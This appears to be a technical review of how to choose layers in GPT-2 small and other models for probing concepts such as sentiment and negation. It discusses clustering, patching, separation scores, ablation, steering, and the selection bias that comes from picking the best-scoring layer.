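| 3 | 65.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 84.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 71.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 65.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 68.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 31.6% | 58.3% | 33.3% |

Adjective accuracy stays at 100% up to point 9, falls to 91.7% at points 10 and 11, and then drops sharply. Verb accuracy reaches 100% at point 1 and stays there up to point 11. A researcher who tested only adjectives could choose to probe the embedding. One who tested only verbs might choose point 1, and one who tested only adverbs might choose a point near the middle, around point 6.

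The verb result is weak support for moving from point 0 to point 1. All the adjective and verb percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so each test probably had 12 items, and 83.3% means two mistakes. With only eight verbs, some must appear more than once among 12 reviews. At point 0, a repeated verb in the same position has the same vector, so both mistakes could come from one verb. The template also makes the verb test easier after point 0. The adjective precedes the verb and has the same sentiment, so attention in block 0 can copy that sentiment to the verb's position. A perfect score at point 1 may partly reflect the adjective.

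The adverb test avoids this problem. Every prompt opens with "The traveller", so the words before the adverb give no information about its sentiment. Later blocks can only change how the model represents the adverb's own sentiment, and by point 6 that representation is much closer to the one for adjectives.

The poor start has two possible explanations. Some adverbs may be split into several tokens, with a final token such as "ly" that carries no sentiment until attention brings in information from the earlier ones. Or the adverbs may lie to one side of the adjectives, so that every adverb ends up in the same cluster. In a balanced test, that would give exactly 50%, the score at point 0, even if positive and negative adverbs were perfectly separated. The AUROC would distinguish between the two explanations because it doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

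The scores below 50% at point 12 do not necessarily mean that the model has reversed the sentiment. 2-means produces two unlabeled groups, and if they have little to do with sentiment, the choice of which one counts as positive is close to arbitrary.

### Which differences are larger than the noise

The adverb percentages fit a test of 38 items, with 19 correct at point 0, 32 at point 6 and 12 at point 12. The standard error at point 6 is then

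$$\sqrt{\frac{0.842 \times 0.158}{38}} \approx 0.059 ,$$

or about 6 percentage points. Near 50% it is about 8 points. If the two scores were independent, the difference between points 0 and 6 would have a standard error of about 10 points, and the observed difference is 34. The fall from point 6 to point 12 is 53 points. Both are too large to be noise.

The middle of the curve is much less certain. Point 6 beats point 4 by only two adverbs, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. It beats point 7 by five and points 3 and 8 by seven. Every point is tested on the same 38 adverbs, so a fair comparison uses only the adverbs on which two points disagree. If points 6 and 8 disagree on just seven adverbs and all seven favour point 6, a fair coin would produce a split that lopsided 1.6% of the time. Any disagreement in the other direction would weaken the evidence. For point 7, the equivalent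 best case is five disagreements that all favour point 6, which gives 6.3%. These figures also don't account for point 6 having been picked because it scored highest.

The adverb results therefore give good reason to avoid both ends of the model and some reason to prefer points 4 to 6 over point 8, but they don't show that point 6 is the best choice.

In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks, accuracy on adverbs also peaked well after the embedding. It was between 47% and 50% at points 0 to 5, then reached 84.2% at point 8 and 94.7% at point 11. In patching tests on real film reviews, directions found with the templates also tended to transfer best near the middle of the model.

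### How negated words change sign

The word "fail" is negative, but the sentence "You never fail" is not. Tigges and colleagues followed such words through GPT-2 small by projecting their vectors onto the sentiment direction. In the prompt "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain", the projections of "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" started negative and became positive after a few layers.

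The researchers then compared points 1 and 10 on 27 negated words:

| Method | Words that changed sign | Median size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% (27 of 27) | 86% |
| DAS | 96% (26) | 107% |
| 2-means | 96% (26) | 69% |
| Difference of means | 89% (24) | 45% |
| PCA | 78% (21) | 44% |

They measured the size of each change around the mean activation. The result holds for all five methods, but the sample is small. The best control would be the same words without a negation, because vectors change a great deal over nine blocks and a word's score along a fixed direction could drift for reasons unrelated to the negation. If "fail" kept its sign in "You always fail", the change could be attributed to the negation.

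Individual neurons show how the model could do this. Neuron 1605 in block 3's MLP is active on "hesitate" after a negation. To find what drives it, the researchers compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Three attention heads, one in block 1 and two in block 3, contributed most to the difference, along with the MLP in block 2. The head in block 1 attends from "hesitate" to the previous token when that token is "not", but doesn't when it is "always". This resembles the simple scheme in which attention copies "not" to the word and an MLP neuron responds only to the combination.

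Neurons in blocks 5 and 6 respond to related patterns, such as a negative word after "didn't" or the word "but" after "not bad". The researchers call these examples anecdotal, but the examples suggest that GPT-2 small combines some negations with the following word in the first half of the model. Leung's probe on Gemma also detected negated sentiment only after several layers, although it used an average over the whole prompt.

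### Heads that carry sentiment to the next word

The sentiment direction at the adjective can affect the next-word prediction only if attention carries the information to the end of the prompt. To find the heads responsible, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which replaces the output that one component sends to another with the output from a review of the opposite sentiment. They measured the effect on the logit difference, which is the average score of five positive next words, such as "great", minus that of five negative ones.

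The researchers found nine heads. Head 7.1 means head 1 in block 7, with both counts starting at zero. Heads 9.2, 10.1 and 10.4 have large effects on the answer and attend mainly from the last token, " is", to the adjective and the verb. Head 8.5 attends mainly to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Heads 7.1 and 7.5 carry sentiment to that "movie" by attending from it back to the adjective and verb. Patching these two heads through 8.5 and 9.2 changed the logit difference by 7% and 4%. With a lower threshold, the researchers added heads 6.4, 9.10 and 11.9, which do similar jobs with weaker effects.

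This has a practical consequence for anyone who trains a probe on such prompts, because sentiment arrives at different tokens at different depths:

| Token that the probe reads | Heads that bring sentiment there | Readout points just after those heads |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | none needed | 0 |
| Second "movie" | 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | 7 and 8 |
| Final "is" | 8.5, 9.2, 9.10, 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | 9 to 12 |

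A probe on the final "is" may do poorly at point 6, even though adverbs were easiest to classify there when probed at their own position. It could also succeed earlier than the table suggests, because other heads may carry sentiment that a probe can detect to the last token without affecting the answer much.

Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone reversed the model's preference between positive and negative words in 58.3% of cases. Patching all directions reversed it in 97%. One direction out of 768 thus accounts for about 60% of the reversals, and the rest depend on information outside it.

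Language models may commonly store sentiment on neutral words. Tigges and colleagues studied this further in Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model they found that could handle stories about two people with opposite tastes. Patching only the commas after phrases such as "John hates parties" lowered the logit difference by 37%, almost as much as patching the phrases without their commas (38%). When the researchers put 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, the full stops mattered slightly more than the phrases. A probe on punctuation is therefore more likely to detect sentiment than the punctuation's meaning would suggest, at least in Pythia-2.8b and in layers after the sentiment reaches the punctuation.

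### Hatua's patching study

Hatua also patched GPT-2 small, but measured the effect of each patch with a sentiment probe on the final layer instead of the model's next word. In tests that swapped a positive word for a negative one, patching at the word's position had the largest effects in blocks 0 to 3, with a peak at block 0. The effects in these blocks also varied little across sentence contexts, with an average variability of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in blocks 4 to 11.

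A larger test used 8,000 sentence pairs in which context changes the sentiment, for instance through negation, sarcasm or the genre of a film. Blocks 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, blocks 4 to 7 for 39% and blocks 0 to 3 for 15%. Hatua concludes that GPT-2 detects the sentiment of words early and integrates most context late.

The measurement itself could produce much of this pattern. The probe's score is $s = w \cdot x_{12} + b$. Suppose a patch replaces the output of block 11 at the position the probe reads, and let $\Delta a_{11}$ and $\Delta m_{11}$ be the changes in its two sublayers' outputs. The score then changes by

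$$\Delta s = w \cdot (\Delta a_{11} + \Delta m_{11}) ,$$

and no later block can reduce the effect. The final blocks also tend to add the longest vectors, so replacing their output can move the score further. If the patch instead replaces the whole residual-stream vector at that position, the bias is even clearer. At point 12, the probe simply reads the other sentence's vector, whichever block did the work.

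Patches at a sentiment word can have the opposite bias. If the probe reads the last token, a change at " great" reaches it only through attention in later blocks. Later patches leave fewer blocks to carry the change over, and a patch after block 11 leaves none. So the effect of patching a word should peak early even if later blocks keep refining its sentiment.

The "strong positive" category in the contextual dataset supports this suspicion. It only swaps words such as "incredible" for words such as "abysmal", yet its effect peaked at block 11, while the same kind of swap peaked at block 0 in the word-level test. The gap could come from how the two tests measured the effect, but it can't come from a difference between words and context.

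The counts don't agree either. Hatua describes 14 types of context but reports results for 15, of which 8 peak at block 11 and 7 in blocks 0 to 2. "Conditional vs actual" appears in both groups. Counting it only in the late group leaves 8 late and 6 early types, which matches the reported 57% and 43%. A more serious conflict is that the paper lists blocks 9, 10 and 11 as the three strongest for 13 types. If both results use the same measure of effect, a type that peaks in blocks 0 to 2 can't be among those 13, so at most 8 types could qualify.

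Simple negation was in the late group, while complex double negation peaked at block 1. The study is reasonable evidence that changes in late blocks affect a late probe, but weak evidence that GPT-2 small first computes negation in those blocks.

### A different measure puts negation earlier

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, scored their patches by next-word probability and found the largest effects in the middle of the model. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences and defined a negation effect score for a target word $t$:

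$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative text}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated text}) .$$

A test to locate the effect used sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump". Replacing the attention output at the last token before the target with the output from the affirmative version changed the score most in blocks 4 and 5, and the strongest heads included 5.11 and 4.4. Later blocks had smaller or mixed effects.

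The researchers count a positive NES as a failure, but a positive value only means that the negation made the target less likely. A model that handles negation correctly should give "France" a lower probability after "Paris is not the capital of" than after "Paris is the capital of", which would make the score positive. GPT-2 small failed on every sentence pair about capitals by the researchers' criterion, but at least some of those failures may be correct behaviour.

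This affects what the heads appear to do, but not where the largest changes occur. Removing the selected heads raised the score on the template sentences. The researchers interpret this as weaker sensitivity to negation, but by the ordinary meaning of the formula, the gap between the two sentences grew. On xNot360, an outside set of 360 sentence pairs, removing the heads lowered the score only from 0.762 to 0.755, which is too small a change to conclude much about natural text.

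The late blocks in Hatua's study and the middle blocks here needn't contradict each other, because the model could combine "not" with the following word in the first half and later heads could carry the result to the final position. The neurons and heads that Tigges and colleagues found fit this order. A larger model may work similarly, since *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that attention in that model's middle layers builds the negated meaning and later MLPs promote matching words. To test this in GPT-2 small, a researcher could patch the negated word and the last token separately, block by block, and score both patches by the same next-word difference.

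### How a probe can read sentiment where clustering fails

Hatua's final-layer probe classified 95% of held-out examples correctly, while 2-means at point 12 got only 33.3% of adjectives right. Unlike the clustering, the probe is trained with labels, which help it distinguish sentiment from larger differences between the vectors.

A single unrelated direction can mislead the clustering even when a probe classifies sentiment accurately. Suppose there are equally many positive and negative examples, and their scores along the sentiment direction are normally distributed within each class with standard deviation $\sigma$. A probe that uses only this direction reaches 95% accuracy if the class averages are about $3.3\sigma$ apart. Now add one unrelated direction, with normally distributed values of standard deviation $\tau$. Splitting the examples by sentiment lowers their average squared distance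 from the group centres by about $2.8\sigma^2$. Splitting them along the unrelated direction lowers it by $2\tau^2/\pi$, or about $0.64\tau^2$. The unrelated split therefore gives tighter clusters once $\tau$ exceeds about $2.1\sigma$, while the probe's accuracy is still 95%. This condition is easy to meet at the end of GPT-2 small, where a few coordinates dominate.

Sentiment probes trained on labelled data also remain accurate at the last layer of related models. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trained linear sentiment probes on MDLM and SEDD, two models with GPT-2's twelve-layer architecture that generate text by diffusion, repeatedly refining corrupted text instead of adding one word at a time. In MDLM, accuracy rose from 80.9% at layer 0 to 84.4% at layer 11. In SEDD, it fell from 81.5% to 77.8% at layer 4, then rose to a maximum of 83.2% at layer 11. This is only indirect evidence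 about GPT-2 small, because a diffusion model doesn't have to turn each vector into a prediction of the next token.

The 95% and the 33.3% also come from different sentences and different test words. If Hatua's training and validation sentences shared sentiment words, part of the probe's score could come from recognising those words. Training a logistic regression on the film-review adjectives at point 12, and testing it on the same held-out words as the clustering test, would show how much of the gap comes from the labels alone.

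## How a concept's direction changes with depth, and whether the model uses it

Probes at two layers can be equally accurate but use different directions for the same concept. Suppose positive sentences average (1, 0) on two coordinates at one layer and negative sentences average (−1, 0), while at a later layer the averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the sentences in each class lie close to their average, a probe trained at either layer classifies them all correctly at that layer. But the first probe uses only the first coordinate, which is close to zero for every sentence at the later layer, so its accuracy there is close to chance. Even when accuracy is similar across layers, a probe trained at one layer may therefore fail at another.

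The cosine similarity between the difference-of-means directions at two points, $\cos(d_j, d_k)$, measures how far the direction has turned. In the example it is 0, and a complete reversal would give −1.

The direction can turn even though blocks only add to the residual stream. Averages add up in the same way as the vectors themselves, so

$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \delta_k ,$$

where $\delta_k$ is block $k$'s average output for positive examples minus its average output for negative ones. If $d_k = (1, 0)$ and $\delta_k = (0, 3)$, then $d_{k+1} = (1, 3)$ and the cosine between the two is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32.

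In this case the old probe still works, because the classes are still 1 apart along its direction. It fails if later blocks cancel that gap or add a lot of unrelated variation along the same direction. Later blocks may also shift all the examples by the same amount, which puts the old threshold in the wrong place and lowers accuracy but not AUROC. A low cosine means that a probe may not transfer, but only testing it on the new layer shows whether it does.

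### The separation score

Henry, an independent researcher, measures these changes in many models, including GPT-2 small, in two 2026 preprints. *Geometric Evolution Maps* follows concept directions through 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, using a method from its companion paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone*. In the second versions of both, from August 2026, Henry withdraws several claims made in the first versions, from May.

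The method starts from a separation score, the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(V_+ + V_-)}} .$$

Here $V_+$ is the total variance of the positive examples, summed over all coordinates, and $V_-$ is the same for the negative ones. You can compute the score without training a probe. If the averages are 2 apart and each class has a total variance of 4, the score is $2/\sqrt{4} = 1$.

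Two layers with the same score can differ greatly in how well a probe does, because the score ignores the direction of the spread. Suppose the averages differ by 2 on the first coordinate and not at all on the second, and the values are normally distributed and independent:

| | Variance on the first coordinate | Variance on the second coordinate | Separation score | Accuracy of the best linear probe |
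|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1 | 98% |
| Layer B | 3.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 70% |

Most of layer A's spread is perpendicular to the concept's direction and does no harm. Henry acknowledges this limit and notes that a few coordinates often dominate the total variance. In GPT-2 small this happens especially in the late layers, so the separation curve may not peak at the same layer as the depth profile.

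### How far the direction turns

Henry used 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation, formality and deception, with 250 pairs of passages for each (249 for one). Fourteen language models wrote the passages. In each pair, one passage expresses the concept and the other was meant to cover the same topic without it. Human raters found that for three concepts, many of the second passages expressed the opposite instead. Henry took the activations from the last token of each passage. Henry's layer 0 is the output of the first block, which is readout point 1, so GPT-2 small's layer 11 is point 12.

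For each concept and model, Henry plotted the separation score against depth and cut the curve at the low points between its peaks. Henry calls each piece a "concept allocation zone" and interprets it as the layers over which the concept forms. Because the method always divides the whole model into zones, they don't show that a concept forms only in certain layers.

The cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285 over the 493 combinations of model and concept, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of them. GPT-2 small had the lowest average of the 29 models, 0.103, just below GPT-2 medium's 0.104. Qwen2.5-3B had the highest, 0.489.

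Assuming that both classes form round clouds gives a rough estimate of a probe's accuracy at such cosines. Along a direction with cosine $c$ to the layer's own direction, the distance between the class averages shrinks to a fraction $c$ of its full value. If the layer's own probe is 98% accurate, a probe at a cosine of 0.285 would get about 72% right and one at 0.103 about 58%, even with the best possible threshold. Real activations don't form round clouds, so a transferred probe could do better or worse.

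Noise in the estimates explains little of the change in direction between layers. Henry split the pairs for each concept in half, estimated the direction from each half at the same layer, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.970 between the two estimates across seven models. However, this check used the layer with the clearest separation. Directions at the start of a zone are harder to estimate, so two estimates of an unchanged direction might agree less well there.

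How the zones are drawn matters more. The direction has more room to turn in a wide zone, and the cosine fell as the number of layers in a zone rose (a correlation of −0.53). Judging by where the paper places its end, the first zone covered all or nearly all of GPT-2 small for 11 of the 17 concepts. For those concepts, the cosine compares the direction at the start of the model with the direction at its end, where a few large coordinates can greatly change a difference-of-means direction. GPT-2 small also had the fastest rotation per layer of the models in the set, so wide zones can't be the only reason for its low average.

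Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a direction that completely reversed between two layers would count as unchanged. A probe trained at one of those layers and applied at the other would get most labels wrong.

### Curves with several peaks

Separation curves often have more than one peak. Henry found at least two zones in 380 of the 493 combinations (77%), with an average of 2.21 zones per combination. The count depends on how much a peak must stand out to qualify. In GPT-2 XL, Henry found seven zones across seven concepts when the threshold was 10% of the curve's maximum, and ten when it was 0.5%.

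For credibility in GPT-2 XL, the peaks were at layers 9 and 45 of 48. If a researcher picks the highest peak, a small change in the data could move the choice from one end of the model to the other, where the probe would measure something different. Across 34 cases with several peaks, Henry found that the average cosine between the shallow and deep directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The two peaks may belong to separate features or to one direction that turns gradually, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

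Henry tested whether the shallow peak reflects individual words and the deep one their combination. The test compared the directions at both peaks with the embeddings of words related to the concept, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The cosines were about 0.02 at both peaks, with no detectable difference between them. This doesn't rule the idea out, because even the shallow directions come after at least one block, which can rewrite word information in a new direction. But it was one of seven predictions Henry had published before the analysis, and the second version of the paper confirms none of them.

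### A proposed layer and the test it failed

If the direction keeps turning inside a zone, it seems sensible to read the concept just after the zone ends, at what Henry calls the handoff layer (for the last zone, this is the last layer). The direction is steadier there but still moves. When a zone ended before the last layer, the cosine between the zone's final direction and the next layer's averaged 0.828.

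To compare the handoff layer with the separation peak, Henry removed the concept's direction from the activations at each. With $u$ as the direction scaled to length 1, this ablation replaces every vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u .$$

The score measured how much separation remained at the model's final layer, and lower scores were better. When a concept had several zones, the removal took place in all of them at once.

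Removing a concept at the handoff layer worked better than removing it at the peak in 341 of 493 cases (69.2%). But the handoff layer is never shallower than the peak it is compared with, and later removal leaves fewer blocks to rebuild the concept before the final layer. Henry therefore repeated the comparison with control layers at closely matched depths, one for each zone. Removal at the handoff layer worked better than at the control layer in 263 of 493 cases (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance.

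The paper's first version reported the opposite. Its control removed the direction at a single, fairly shallow layer, while the handoff side removed it at every zone, so the comparison mostly measured the number and depth of the layers. The corrected control also has a weakness. No layer follows the last zone, so in 453 cases at least one control layer had to come from inside a zone. The handoff layers did better in only 16 of the 40 cases without this problem, so the weakness is unlikely to hide a real advantage.

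The choice between the handoff layer and the peak hardly mattered for a probe that only reads activations. In six models, none of them a GPT-2, the average AUROC at the two layers differed by less than 0.006 with either of the two methods Henry used to find the direction.

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium did worst in the removal test, with the handoff layer ahead for only one of 17 concepts in each model. Removal at the handoff layer increased the final separation for 12 of the 17 concepts in GPT-2 small, 10 in GPT-2 medium, and none in the other 27 models. Pythia-160M and OPT-125M have 12 layers, like GPT-2 small, so a small number of layers can't be the whole explanation. Henry does not determine the cause.

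The algebra points to a possible measurement problem. At the layer where the removal happens, the new difference between the class averages is

$$d - (d \cdot u)\,u = 0 \quad \text{if} \quad u = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert} .$$

For 11 of the 17 concepts in GPT-2 small, the first zone seems to run to the end of the model, so the direction comes from the last layer, and the removal and scoring also happen there. Removing the direction should therefore leave zero separation. But the separation rose for 12 of the 17 concepts, which must include at least six of these 11.

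This suggests that the steps didn't all use the same vectors. The paper numbers layers as Hugging Face's `hidden_states` does, and for GPT-2 the last entry there comes after the final normalisation. If the direction came from that entry but was removed from the raw output of block 11, it would not match the activations it was removed from. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why the other model families were not affected. Until someone checks it, the increase is weak evidence about how GPT-2 small represents these concepts.

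### Reading a concept, removing it and changing the output

A high probe score shows that a concept can be read from the model's activations. A researcher can test whether a particular direction carries that information by removing the direction and checking whether the probe fails. Showing that the model uses the concept requires a further test, in which changing the activations changes the model's predictions.

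Concepts are usually easy to read. In the same six models, Henry compared logistic regression with the difference of means at the same layer and on the same held-out passages. Their average AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.965, respectively. Most of this gap came from a minority of cases. Logistic regression added 0.002 where the difference of means already scored at least 0.99, and 0.119 where the difference of means scored below 0.95. So when the difference of means scores poorly at a layer, the method may have failed to read a concept that is still readable there.

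Removing one direction can destroy most of this readability. In a GPT-2 model, the AUROC on held-out examples fell from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry quotes this result from another paper in the same series and calls the model only "GPT-2". The series covers all four GPT-2 sizes, so the model may not be GPT-2 small.

A large drop is mathematically expected, because once the class averages coincide, a linear probe at that layer can't learn anything useful from those examples. It failed on summed word vectors in the negation task for the same reason. On new examples, the averages coincide only as closely as the estimated direction matches the true one, which leaves some difference between the classes that the probe can use. A nonlinear probe might also find differences in the spread of the two classes.

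The direction was poorly estimated in Gemma-2-2B, where two halves of the data gave directions with a cosine of only 0.62 to 0.90. Removing the estimated direction left the AUROC at about 0.95. Henry estimates that Gemma-2-2B would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as the GPT-2 model for an equally stable direction. If a probe still detects the concept after the removal, the researcher may have removed the wrong direction.

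The usual control is to remove a random direction instead. Removing the concept's direction lowered the final separation by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The 66.3% average excludes cases where the removal failed to lower the separation, which were concentrated in GPT-2 small and medium. Random directions are also a weak control, because in 768 dimensions a random direction captures on average only 1/768 of any given vector's squared length. Henry calls the test partly circular because the separation score measures the same difference that the removal deletes, so only the effect that reaches later layers is informative.

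There is less evidence about effects on the model's output. In a pilot that Henry reports, removing concept directions affected next-token predictions in a way specific to those directions in 27 of 28 models, but removing them at the separation peak did no better than removing them at a matched control layer. For GPT-2 small, the strongest evidence that the model uses a concept's direction still comes from patching sentiment in film reviews, where swapping a single direction often reversed the model's preferred next word.

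### Why the best layer to read may be the wrong one to change

Steering means adding a direction to the activations to push the model towards a concept. If a researcher adds $\alpha d$ at point $k$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, the final vector becomes

$$x_{12} + \alpha d + r ,$$

where $r$ is the resulting change in the outputs of the later blocks. Leaving the final normalisation aside, the score of a token with embedding $e_t$ then changes by

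$$\alpha\,(e_t \cdot d) + e_t \cdot r .$$

The first term is large only if the direction aligns with the token's embedding. The second term depends on whether later blocks respond to the direction. A probe can work without either condition, because it only requires a difference between the two classes.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose only the second coordinate determines whether "great" scores higher than "terrible". A probe at the earlier point reads sentiment perfectly from the first coordinate. But steering along that coordinate doesn't directly change which word scores higher, so it works only if a later block turns the first coordinate into the second.

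In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) compared probing with steering in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. A trained logistic regression classified examples with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect on the probability of the target word. The probe's accuracy may be weaker evidence than it looks, because in the arithmetic task 74 prompts had the target answer and 546 did not. If the probe learned to tell these groups apart, always answering "no" would have been right 88% of the time.

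The logit lens was a better guide to where steering works. For each layer, Billa measured how often the lens ranked the correct answer first. On five kinds of prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "2 + 5 =", this share was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering became effective at about the same depth. In one demonstration, Billa added a direction meant to replace London with Paris. Adding it at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while adding it at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect.

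Part of this agreement comes from depth, since both the lens's accuracy and the effect of steering increase towards the last layers. With depth held constant, the correlation between them fell but stayed clearly positive, at 0.51. Choosing a layer with the lens also gave the best layer, or one very near it, for four of the five kinds of prompts. For geography, it gave layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of its effect at layer 22.

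Late layers are not always the best choice. Billa could control whether a small Llama model refused requests by steering at its middle layer. The main experiments also required a single correct next word, which favours layers where the model has already begun to predict that word. A concept such as sentiment or formality affects many words at once, and an earlier layer may suit it better because more of the model's blocks come after it and can respond to the change.

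Billa found that, across concepts, the lens correlated much more weakly with the effect of steering in Pythia-160M (0.42) than in Pythia-6.9B (0.86). Billa did not test GPT-2, but Pythia-160M is the tested model closest in size to GPT-2 small.

A researcher can also intervene too late. In the film reviews, a probe may still detect sentiment at the adjective at point 12, but no attention layers remain to carry a change from there to the final "is". An intervention at point 12 can affect the next word only if it is made at the "is" itself.

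## Rules for choosing a layer and how well they hold up

A researcher who only wants to read a concept can ignore how many blocks follow the readout point, but still has thirteen points to choose from. Five rules are common: take the last layer, a layer at a fixed relative depth, the layer with the best cross-validated score, the earliest layer that ties for best, or several layers at once.

### Choosing without a sweep

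Probing the last layer assumes that the final vector keeps everything the earlier layers made readable, but GPT-2's training doesn't ensure this. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) tested the assumption by training probes for gender, race, religion and age at every layer of GPT-2 small and BERT-base, which also has twelve layers. The last layer was never the best, and the best layer's AUROC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher.

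The best layer was often layer 1 or 2, probably because the sentences name a group directly, with words such as "man" or "woman". The probes read an average over all tokens, so detecting one such word is enough. On the easiest data, where every sentence names a group, the choice of layer hardly mattered.

Probing every model at the same relative depth assumes that different models do the same work at the same fraction of their layers. This rule needs no labelled data to choose a layer, and it avoids picking one that scored well by chance. But the best fraction can depend on the concept, even within one model. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours. Deception was most readable at layer 12 (38% of the depth), sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false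 claim, at layer 19 (59%), and awareness that a situation is high-stakes at layer 20 (63%).

*Exploring Concept Depth* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) probed nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families on nine datasets. On tasks where accuracy rose a lot with depth, accuracy tended to level off at a smaller relative depth in the larger models of a family. A relative depth that works for an 8-billion-parameter model may therefore be too early for GPT-2 small. The paper also concluded that simple concepts become readable in shallower layers than complex ones. That conclusion is partly circular, because the paper sorted the datasets into easy and complex partly by how early the probes succeeded.

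Reusing a layer choice is safer between versions of the same model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), the best layer for a truthfulness probe was the same in the base and chat versions of every model family tested.

A fraction of the depth also specifies a layer only roughly in a model with twelve blocks. One recent study used 0.44, which gives $0.44 \times 12 \approx 5.3$ here, or 5 when rounded down. That is point 5 if the number counts finished blocks, but point 6 if it means the output of block 5, since blocks are numbered from 0.

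### Choosing by score

Cross-validation splits the labelled examples into, say, five folds, trains a probe on four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been used for scoring once. The rule is to choose the layer with the best average score. Garg and colleagues chose their layers this way. When they repeated the procedure with new splits, the layers they had chosen stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the best.

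The rule depends on future examples resembling the ones in the folds. At layer 12, Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe had a cross-validated AUROC of 1.000, but on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the best of their five probes at that layer reached 0.706. They tested no other layer on these scenarios, so it is unknown whether another layer would have done better. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* addresses this problem by ranking layers on their average AUROC across domains, which favors layers where a probe still works on a kind of text it wasn't trained on.

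When two layers have exactly equal scores, Garg and colleagues, Bajwa and Poesio, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) all take the earlier one. Exact ties are rare unless the scores reach their maximum, as they did for deception at layers 12 and 13. A looser version of the rule treats all layers within one standard error of the best as tied. In the deception sweep, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so the looser version could treat many layers as tied.

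Choosing the earliest of several tied layers assumes that they are interchangeable. An early layer takes less compute, but it may tie only because the answer can be read from the words alone. In Tigges and colleagues' film reviews, the adjective scores tied from point 0, the embedding, to point 9. Adverb accuracy was at chance at point 0 but much higher at point 4, near the middle of the plateau. The verb plateau had its middle at point 6, where adverbs scored best. These two cases come from one experiment and were chosen with hindsight, but the pattern is plausible because the middle is farthest from both the embedding and the awkward geometry of the last blocks.

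### Combining layers

Probing several layers together makes sense only if each holds something the others lack. That could be true of credibility in GPT-2 XL, where Henry found one peak near the start and another near the end. But neighbouring layers mostly hold the same information, because each point is the previous one plus a block's output. A probe on points 5, 6 and 7 together gets only $x_5$ and the outputs of blocks 5 and 6, and it has 2,304 weights to fit instead of 768.

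The extra weights can do harm only because real data is limited. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two options at four depths of the model Qwen3-8B. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956.

A weighted mix avoids the extra weights. It multiplies the vector at each point by a share $s_k$, with the shares adding up to 1, and sums the results into a single vector of 768 numbers. Writing out the residual stream shows what the mix contains:

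$$\sum_{k=0}^{12} s_k x_k = x_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{11} c_j\,(a_j + m_j), \qquad c_j = \sum_{k=j+1}^{12} s_k .$$

The mix is the ordinary residual stream with the later blocks' outputs scaled down. Giving all 13 points equal shares keeps 12/13 of block 0's output but only 1/13 of block 11's. Reading a single point is the special case where $c_j$, the fraction kept of block $j$'s output, is 1 for every block before that point and 0 for every block after it. A mix can therefore beat a single layer only if including part of the later blocks' output works better than including all or none of it. A mix also doesn't identify a single layer, so it suits someone who wants a good detector more than someone who wants to know where a concept becomes readable.

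### How much the best of thirteen scores exaggerates

Any rule that picks the highest score favours layers that got lucky. Suppose all thirteen points have a true accuracy of 90% and each is tested on 500 examples. The standard error of each score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.0134 ,$$

or 1.3 percentage points. The highest of thirteen independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean. The best score would therefore look about $1.67 \times 1.34 \approx 2.2$ points too high, and a researcher would report 92.2% for a probe that is right 90% of the time.

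Independent scores would require a separate test set for every point. In a real sweep all points share the same examples, and a sentence that is hard at point 6 is usually hard at point 7. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors at any two points, the shared part of the luck moves all thirteen scores together and doesn't affect which one wins. Only the rest counts:

$$\text{optimism} \approx 1.67 \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1 - \rho} .$$

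At 90% accuracy, each probe gets 50 of the 500 examples wrong. If each pair of probes shares 41 of those mistakes, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the optimism drops to about 1 percentage point. The optimism also shrinks when one probe is clearly better than the others, because selecting it then depends less on luck.

The remedy is to choose the layer with the best probe accuracy on a validation set, then score only that layer on a separate test set. Any luck the layer's probe had on the validation examples doesn't carry over to the test set, so on average its test accuracy equals its true accuracy.

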